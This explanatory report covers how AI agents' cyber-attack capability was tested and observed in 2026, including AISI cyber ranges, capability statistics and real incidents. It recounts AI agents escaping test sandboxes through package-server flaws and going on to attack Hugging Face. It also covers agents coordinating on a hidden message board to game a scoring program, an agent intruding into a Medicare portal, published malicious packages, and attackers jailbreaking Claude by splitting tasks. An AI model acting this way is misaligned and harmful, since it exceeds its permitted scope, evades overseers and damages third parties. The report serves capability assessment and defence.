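| Lack of skill | The agent has time and working tools but keeps varying an idea that has already failed | Count as a failure at that step |

Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 runs. Transcripts of the 80 failures show that 8 had a broken test, 10 ended in refusal, 22 ran out of budget while the agent was still making progress, and 40 ended with the agent stuck. Excluding the 8 broken runs, the success rate is 20 out of 92, or 22%. If all 32 refused and unfinished runs had succeeded, it would be 52 out of 92, or 57%. Repeating those 32 runs under better conditions would narrow this range, but another hundred runs under the old conditions would not.

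Testers should write the rules for sorting results before they see any, and read the successes as closely as the failures. Otherwise they can easily explain away every failure of a model they expect to be dangerous, or every success of a model they want to release. Testers may also lack part of the record. When AISI tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing in long simulated cyber runs, according to OpenAI. Testers often can't tell a deliberate mistake from an accidental one by reading the commands alone.

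### Testing without the internet

OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Agents in an AISI evaluation also attacked outside targets that month. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls. It then tested Astra on a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps agents offline and stops them from installing software during a run. OpenAI says these restrictions reduce cheating and give agents fewer ways to escape. They also prevent agents from looking up someone else's exploit.

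Testing agents offline makes the attack less realistic. Real hackers read manuals, download tools, study a company's staff and register accounts. An offline agent has only what testers put on its machine, so testers can mistake a missing tool for a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues supplied no specialised exploitation tools and thought that adding some might raise success rates. In the offline version, an agent can't download them.

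Testers can restore some realism by storing manuals and common tools on the test network. They can also simulate the outside world, as AISI did in its supply-chain test. But a simulated employee may be easier to fool than a real one, and agents may notice the difference, as some did with the local copy of Epoch AI's website.

The change also makes it harder to compare results from before and after the summer. In May, Mythos Preview succeeded at 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 17%, and OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra. But OpenAI used 869 tasks, kept the agent offline, and limited how much text it could produce instead of setting a two-hour time limit. Astra may well be much better at building exploits, but these figures aren't comparable enough to measure the difference.

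## What controlled tests found up to December 2026

In April 2026, an AI agent first completed a simulated attack on a small company network, succeeding in three of ten runs. By the end of November, two newer models had completed an attack on a better defended network in every run that was not cut short. AISI built both networks as cyber ranges. The results cover whole attacks, so they are much better evidence of what agents could do when somebody directed them than a failed probe on a public website is.

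### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The first network, which AISI calls The Last Ones, has a built-in weakness, and the attack on it has 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview, a later model, completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs.

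The conditions were easy in several ways. The agent started with access to the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI provided no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) may have held agents back, since they got further when AISI let them use more tokens and were still improving at the limit.

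AISI repeated the exercise in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With ten runs each, that gap is too small to show that the newer Mythos was better than GPT-5.5.

The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. This range simulates an industrial control system, the kind of network that runs physical machinery, and no earlier model had completed it. The first Mythos Preview had failed a month earlier. Chance may partly explain that failure, because an agent with a one-in-ten chance of completing a range on each run will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

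In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another group of researchers saw GPT-5.5 come close to finishing a different kind of range, with three separate networks and some defences in place. The agent found an administrator's login details in a database, opened a tunnel to the second network and from there reached a service in the third. It took over the machine running that service through a known path traversal flaw, but never found the password it needed for the final step. GPT-5.5 reached about 32% of the goals in at least one of three tries without hints, and about 46% with more concrete hints.

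Path traversal was also among the textbook techniques that agents tried without success on the University of New Mexico's digital library. In *AgentCyberRange* it worked because the software was vulnerable to it, and it let the agent into the last of the three networks. An attack can therefore be sophisticated as a whole even when one of its steps uses a crude technique.

### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the Zero Energy range as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route through a company network where nobody has planted one. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

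The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a separate installation of it, so an administrator of one forest doesn't automatically control the others. Administrators have a special workstation for sensitive work. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and software on its computers monitors for malicious activity.

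Each agent started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login. AISI told it to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in administrator and gave it no hints. A hash is a scrambled form of a password. Windows accepts this type of hash in place of the password for some logins, so anyone with the administrator's hash can take control of the domain.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
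|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with any true success rate above about 78% for this network and this starting point, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound after a run of failures.

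Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model's fastest run solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Several headlines used this five-hour figure, but half the runs took more than 15 hours. The median cost was still 61% lower than for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. No completed run failed, so an attacker in the same conditions wouldn't have had to pay for many failures to get one success.

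The agents' methods surprised AISI as much as their results did. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. They also combined what they learned on different machines. The work drew on cryptography, operating system internals, and the analysis of network protocols, the rules computers follow to communicate. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and regards it as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

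That is probably right, but the earlier ranges gave agents less reason to do research. An agent on The Last Ones could succeed by finding the weakness AISI had put there, so some of the new behaviour may come from the new kind of task. Sol's failure on the same network is better evidence that the Astra models had gained some ability. Knowing where Sol got stuck would make that evidence more informative, because the headline result treats a run that stopped one step short the same as one that never left the Kali machine. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many runs Sol had. Twelve failures in twelve runs, for example, would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 22%.

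### How much easier the test was than a real attack

The models had a better starting position than AISI intended. A mistake in the range's router let them disguise connections from the Kali machine as coming from inside the network. They could reach protected internal services, and the servers that check logins, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models in effect began from "a position of assumed compromise", though still without a login.

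So the test measured what an agent can do once it is inside, and is weak evidence about whether it could have got in. Real attackers are often inside before the difficult work starts, for instance because an employee gave away a password, and real routers contain mistakes too. But an attacker starting outside would have had to find a way in first, and some runs could have ended there. AISI plans to isolate the network better and to test the two starting points separately.

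AISI had also switched off Windows protections that use virtualisation, because they worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets in an isolated part of a computer's memory. The exercise was about stealing a password hash, so Credential Guard would have made a difference if the agents relied on secrets they found in memory, but much less of one if they got their credentials some other way.

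The machines' security updates dated from before September 2026. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, so the updates were at least ten weeks old. An attacker could have used flaws that Microsoft had since fixed. Many real companies are that far behind, but the network isn't quite a hardened target if that means one with current patches.

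The largest difference from a well-run company is that no security team or AI system investigated alerts or disconnected machines, although protective software ran automatically. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted 15 hours, so a team that noticed it early would have had most of a day to respond. The fastest run would have fitted into one night. Diario TI reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought such attacks would be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

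Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. These omissions don't all make it easier. Without users, the agent has nobody to deceive, and without old systems it has fewer forgotten weaknesses to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that the range may be more secure than many live company networks. (Mathur calls it "weakly defended", but that is AISI's description of The Last Ones.)

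Finally, AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public deployment. If an ordinary customer asked either model to do this, the model would probably refuse or a filter would block the request, at least at first.

### "A floor, not a ceiling"

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post reports. That is reasonable, because the agents worked with the internet off and without human help. According to Help Net Security, AISI thinks better software around the model, a larger budget and a person steering the agent could improve the results. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker, which may be the more urgent threat.

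Haigh writes in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he also says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, or provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Both statements can be true. AISI's floor is the least the models can do on a network like this one, with this starting point and no defenders, while Haigh is talking about targets. A model that never fails on Zero Energy might succeed much less often against a company with current patches, Credential Guard and people on duty, and AISI's floor gives no minimum for that case. Haigh estimates that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.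 That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since it is a much weaker claim than saying they could compromise any hardened network.

AISI has less support for its statement that there is currently no evidence that "this acceleration in cyber capabilities" will slow down. Acceleration means that progress is getting faster, and AISI can't measure that with two ranges of different designs. It needs many tasks on a common scale.

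### How a cyber time horizon is fitted

The scale AISI uses is the cyber time horizon. To work one out, evaluators collect tasks of many lengths, estimate how long each takes an expert and record whether the model succeeds. They then fit a curve such as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half. A computer tries different values of *h* and *b* and keeps the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

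A hypothetical model with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1 would complete half of four-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, a stricter measure for people who need reliability, would be one hour.

Evaluators estimate how fast horizons are growing by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same distance, and fitting a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time, which AISI first estimated at 8 months and later revised to 4.7 months. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Going from three-hour tasks to 24-hour tasks takes three doublings, or two years at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one.

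Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. A model with twice the predicted horizon is one doubling, or 4.7 months, ahead of schedule. Two models are too few to establish a new trend, particularly when the evaluators have few long tasks and rough estimates of how long people need for them. But AISI's errors were all underestimates. Its forecasts rose throughout 2026 and progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete the Zero Energy range, Engadget reports. It spent five months building the range, and models completed it the first time AISI used it.

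Evaluators can't estimate a time horizon for either Astra model from Zero Energy. If a model never fails, any sufficiently large horizon *h* fits the data, so they learn only that the horizon is long. If a range has no known attack route, how long a human would take is also unknown unless somebody pays experts to attack it.

Results on one range can change suddenly even when the overall trend is steady. Suppose an older model completes 20% of tasks of a certain length, and a newer one has a horizon 50% longer. With *b* = 1, the formula predicts that the newer model will complete only about 27% of them, averaged over many different tasks. On a single task, repeated runs tend to succeed or fail together, because the agent needs the same few skills each time. One new skill can take an agent from never finishing that task to finishing it almost every time, while its average over all tasks rises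 by a few percentage points.

### Irregular's tests of Astra and Sol

Irregular's tests have more challenges, so they help show whether the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was specific to one network. On FrontierCyber, where agents attack real products with no planted flaws, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large across so many challenges.

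| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The short tasks of the first two kinds showed only a modest difference between the models because scores had little room left to improve. On whole attacks, though, Astra was more than twice as successful. It succeeded at least once on nine of the ten CyScenarioBench scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

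Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used open-source database. The flaw let an attacker who could reach the server over a network run commands on it and read its data. Irregular reproduced it in several versions of the database, including the latest. Finding this flaw is a much more serious skill than SQL injection, because the flaw was in the database software itself and not in a carelessly built website.

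Astra did no better than Sol on the evasion tasks, even though both had plenty of room to improve. If these tasks resemble hiding from a security team, Astra improved most at breaking into systems and barely improved at doing so unnoticed. That would fit with Haigh's caution about Zero Energy, where the agents had no security team to hide from.

Irregular says that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI reports that the same model solved Zero Energy, a network AISI calls hardened, every time. These results are compatible because the two organisations use "hardened" for different things. Irregular tested current products, and some of its challenges may have no solution that anyone could find. AISI's network had strong architecture, but also older patches, some missing protections and a faulty router. Together,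 the results put GPT-6 Astra's capability somewhere between "small and weakly defended" targets and "fully hardened" ones, a range that includes many real companies.

### Open-weight models

Both Astra models run on servers that OpenAI or its partners control, so customers work under OpenAI's safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusal training, and no company sees what they do with it. The abilities of open-weight models therefore matter more for deliberate misuse than their place in a ranking suggests.

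In July, AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's published comparison of Kimi K3 with other models used ExploitBench, so it covers only one part of an attack.

Help Net Security quotes Haigh as saying that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, according to AISI's reporting. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time holds, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as the best open one can. With the same lag, an open model similar in ability to GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September, would arrive between January and March 2027. Haigh says this will likely happen during 2027.

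By the same calculation, an open equivalent of the April version of Mythos Preview would appear between August and October 2026. Anyone could plausibly download a model capable of completing The Last Ones by December, though this is an inference from an average. Developers choose when to release a model and whether to publish its weights. An open model that has caught up on a benchmark may also still be worse at sustaining a long attack.

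### What the earlier failures were worth

The record so far contains several tests on which a strong model had no successes at all.

| Test | Who scored zero | The next result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Every public model before April 2026 | Mythos Preview, April: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April | Newer Mythos Preview, May: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 |
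| FrontierCyber, Elite | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra: none |

In three of the four cases, one model's zero was almost no help in predicting how the next model would do. The exception is the Elite challenges, where the zero lasted. These cases are somewhat skewed toward zeros that didn't last, because evaluators build ranges that they expect to be just out of reach, and people write about a test when a model first completes it. AISI tested Sol on Zero Energy in the same study as the Astra models, so nobody had time to be reassured by Sol's failure. If AISI had finished the range in July, that failure might have reassured people for about two months.

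Partial progress was a better guide on The Last Ones. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average about two months before Mythos Preview finished, but that average didn't indicate how soon a model would finish. If the 32 steps formed a single chain and were equally hard, a model that averaged 16 steps would have about a 95% chance of completing each one and would finish the whole attack in roughly 22% of runs. In ten runs, it would have about a 90% chance of finishing at least once. Opus 4.6 never finished, so a few difficult steps probably stopped it. A list of the steps where its runs ended would have been a better warning than the average, because AISI could have used it to see which skills the next model needed.

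That kind of warning is harder to get from Zero Energy because a range without an intended route has no list of steps to count, although AISI could still record which machines and forests an agent had reached. For Zero Energy, the warning came from other tests. Sol was already completing 27% of attempts on CyScenarioBench. OpenAI had rated Sol one level below Critical, and in August it announced that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

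Failures on public websites gave no such warning. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs in the same month that agents linked to OpenAI sent textbook injections to Data USA. Those agents may have been running on a different model, but anyone who judged OpenAI's technology by the injections alone would have badly underestimated it.

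## Intrusions that succeeded and how they compare

On 17 June 2026, agents tried a textbook injection attack on the US Department of Education's website, apparently without success. The next day, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and ran their own code on dozens of its servers. The Hugging Face attack took far more skill than any of the failed attempts on public websites, but it is harder to judge how much skill the Medicare intrusion took.

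### Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which they build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their maximum capability. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-5.6 Sol played a part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and never intended to release it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software from a package server inside OpenAI's network.

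The fullest outside account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and transcripts for METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found that they could leave messages for one another on the package server, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

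Only a small share of all the agents joined the attack, but of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of the results, however long it ran. Testing agents one at a time could therefore miss part of what such a group can do.

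Most of the agents on the board had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The intrusion covered the whole attack chain:

1. On 8 July, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the package server to reach the internet.
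2. On 10 July, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
3. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose secrets when it processed the file. Another agent reproduced the trick, and hundreds more then dropped other projects to join in.
4. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours after this first foothold, agents had administrative control of several groups of machines.
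5. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and parts of private datasets.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts, including 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of about five a minute.

Many of the agents' other attempts failed. An agent running on Sol took over one server but couldn't read the wider secrets it asked for. Another agent replaced a trusted package with its own version, but no other machine ran it. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to trick the program that scored their tasks, although that was the purpose of the whole effort. Anyone who had seen only these attempts would have greatly underestimated how dangerous the agents were.

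In one case, an attempt failed shortly before a similar one succeeded. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch pages from the internet for it. By 26 May, other agents had made the same general technique work, partly with information from an earlier message board. The agents may have become more skilled in those 18 days, or they may just have had better information.

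OpenAI also found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. This is direct evidence that agents can learn to probe in training, which Cable and colleagues could only suggest from the traces on urlquery.net. The finding makes their explanation more plausible, though the agents they traced may have run on a different model.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

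Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to a summary of its findings quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Their explanation is probably better, because they could read the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face could see only the actions.

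Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret strings that prove a task is complete. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the strings, so they didn't simply submit them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without accessing Hugging Face.

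Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined because it would help the other agents. This contradicts the heading Fortune (2026) used for its account of the motive, "The AI didn't know it was hacking". The transcripts fit better with a comment Fortune quotes from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

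The independent investigation covered only the dates OpenAI chose, and the agreement excluded the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. Their work supports the account of how the agents under investigation behaved, but it can't confirm OpenAI's claim that those agents "successfully attack[ed] hardened production environments".

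Hugging Face does not seem to have been a hardened target, because an uploaded dataset could run code on one of its servers. From there, the agents collected credentials that gave them access to other parts of the network. The package server intrusion is better evidence of skill, because the agents found at least three flaws in Artifactory, the commercial product it ran, that its maker, JFrog, hadn't known about. JFrog later worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and test the fixes.

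### The Medicare statistics portal

The agent in the Medicare case had an ordinary research task about public spending on health. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States).

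Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests and that the agent "found a way around those blocks". His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" but called the impact "relatively minor". Both statements appear in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Journalists and security researchers soon questioned whether this was a hack. In *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) confirmed from archived code that the portal sent visitors to an entrance that required no login, as Aviv Nahum also pointed out. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the same outlet it was unclear whether the incident was "a hack in the normal sense of the term".

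These doubts look weaker now that OpenAI's email to Services Australia is public. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to make the server "carry out instructions sent through the public reporting interface". The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed. Guest access let the agent reach the portal without a password, but it had to exploit a flaw to make the server follow its instructions, so "hack" is a fair description.

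The portal was not a difficult target. It was an old system for aggregate statistics, and after the intrusion the responsible minister asked for its data to move to a better-protected government platform. The government also ordered a rapid review, which might have shown how easy the flaw was to find, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published the review's 18 recommendations without its findings.

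The intrusion probably took more skill than adding "or 1=1" to a search, because the agent had to work out what the interface would accept. It also wrote a harmless file and read it back, as a professional tester might do to confirm that a flaw is real. The intrusion was still much less impressive than the attack on Hugging Face. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no sign that the agent took any credentials or set up lasting access, and that Albanese said there was no evidence of a broader compromise of the network.

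The Australian government didn't notice the intrusion. OpenAI found it in August while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, then waited until 10 September to email an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia's staff opened the email about 36 hours later, 12 weeks after the agent got in.

The government's first assurances about other websites also proved too optimistic. In September, Marles said agents' interactions with three more Australian sites, including that of the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI later said its agents had hacked a New South Wales government website in June and seen historical non-public data, according to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)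 reports that the state's premier identified the target as a research database at the crime statistics office. The early American and Canadian statements that nothing had happened may well be right, but the Australian case is a reason to recheck them after a fuller search of the logs.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations that its agents targeted them. That number isn't a count of successful intrusions, because OpenAI also notifies organisations when it can't tell whether the information involved was meant to be public.

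### Other incidents during tests

Agents also attacked outside organisations during tests by AISI, Anthropic and Google. Meta has reported cyberattacks by agents running on its models too.

AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions came from 10 of its 122 runs, and an agent that took one tended to take another. About 8% of runs had at least one unsanctioned action (Wilson interval 4.5% to 14%).

In one of these incidents, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to a real open-source project. The attack wasn't crude, and it failed because the project's maintainer rejected the code.

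Anthropic's models had more success with a similar method. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download code, and the package ran on 15 systems. Anyone can publish a new package on PyPI without a maintainer's approval. The difference in outcomes may therefore be due more to who was checking the code than to the agents' hacking skill.

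Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the search had found no similar cases on Australian websites.

Google's Gemini, by contrast, got into three companies in May using only guessed or publicly listed passwords. Success seems to be a poor measure of skill, because it would place Gemini's agents above the AISI agent that wrote malicious code for an open-source project.

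All these agents had instructions to hack something, so the Medicare case is better evidence of what an agent might do on an ordinary research task.

### Attacks that people directed

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by breaking the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

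Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from looking for flaws to exploiting them. Most of the software was standard and freely available. Claude ran these tools, interpreted the results and decided what to try next, much faster than a person could.

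Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as secret discoveries. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A person had to check the results, which used up some of the time that automation saved.

Only a small number of the thirty attacks succeeded. If the number was between three and five, the success rate was 10% to 17%, and at least 25 organisations saw only a failed attack. Each might have concluded from its own logs that the attacker wasn't very good. A failed attempt on one website can be part of a campaign that is succeeding elsewhere, and the website's owner usually can't tell.

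Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers asked Claude to do but had a less complete view of the victims' networks. Anthropic sells Claude for security work and benefits if people think Claude is powerful. But it had little to gain from admitting that criminals had used prompts to get past Claude's safeguards, or that Claude made things up.

A year later, reports described attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department as AI-assisted. That term covers both an attacker who uses a chatbot to translate a fraudulent email and one who lets an agent run the whole intrusion. Only the second would be evidence of an agent's offensive capability. To tell them apart, investigators need the attacker's prompts or the AI company's records, because a victim's logs may look the same whether a person or an agent typed the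 commands.

### Simple techniques and weak targets

In nearly all these cases, something made the attack easier than it would have been against a well-run organisation.

| Case | What made it easier | What took skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Users' credentials were public, and servers could run code from uploaded files | Finding unknown flaws in the package server and moving through the network |
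| Medicare portal | It was an old system that admitted guests | Making the server run instructions, though it is hard to say how difficult this was |
| Gemini and three companies | Passwords were guessable or already public | Very little |
| GTG-1002 | People chose the targets and checked the results | Running long attacks with little supervision |
| AISI and the open-source project | Nothing obvious, and the attack failed | Writing malicious code that might pass as useful |

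Axios wrote on 3 October 2026 that agents may be dangerous even if they never become expert hackers, because many systems are weak and agents can try simple techniques on them at machine speed. The Gemini case fits this argument closely, and the Medicare case fits it fairly well.

But successful intrusions, like the failures in Cable and colleagues' two reports, are a poor sample for estimating how many systems are weak.

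An agent's speed also adds little to the simplest attacks. If a standard injection string works on a site, an automated scanner has probably already found the flaw. Agents are more dangerous when an attack needs some adaptation that a scanner can't provide and a person wouldn't bother to make.

Suppose there are 1,000 small websites. Thirty fall to the standard attacks that scanners send. Another 100 have a flaw that a competent person could find and exploit in two hours, and the remaining 870 are secure. Checking every site would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, so nobody does it. A thousand agents with the same ability could do it in an afternoon, and the number of vulnerable sites that attackers find would rise from 30 to 130. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how agents could do much more damage than people without being more skilled.

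Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between detection of a vulnerability and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether both figures are averages over the same kind of vulnerability, and Burke was arguing for a new law at the time. Even a much smaller drop would matter to an organisation that installs security updates once a month. It would make no difference where an organisation has left a password in a public file, because an attacker can use the password without a new vulnerability.

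Defenders can also use AI to work faster. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models helped the company notice the attack, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use an open-weight model on its own computers, which a smaller organisation might not have had ready.

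### Poor security or new skill

Sceptics reply that these incidents result from poor security and careless deployment, not new skill. Much evidence supports the claim of carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

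OpenAI's later experiments also support the sceptics. When OpenAI ran a model with the software and instructions its customers use, the model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in reassuring customers, but an effect that large is hard to dismiss. It is also consistent with AISI's finding that one sentence about scope prevented most of Astra's worst attacks.

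The claim that the agents had no new skill is much weaker because of events at OpenAI in early July. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrative control of the package server. The staff shut the server down, blocked the flaw the agents had used and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later, agents were on the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw.

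Poor security can't fully explain the agents' success. OpenAI should have isolated them better, but it had just fixed the weakness it knew of, and the agents found another in a commercial product that many companies use. A person who did that could reasonably be called a skilled hacker. The agents did have unusual advantages. There were a great many of them, they shared what they learned, and they had already spent weeks exploring the same server. This makes it harder to judge any single agent's skill, but a criminal with enough money could arrange most of the same advantages.

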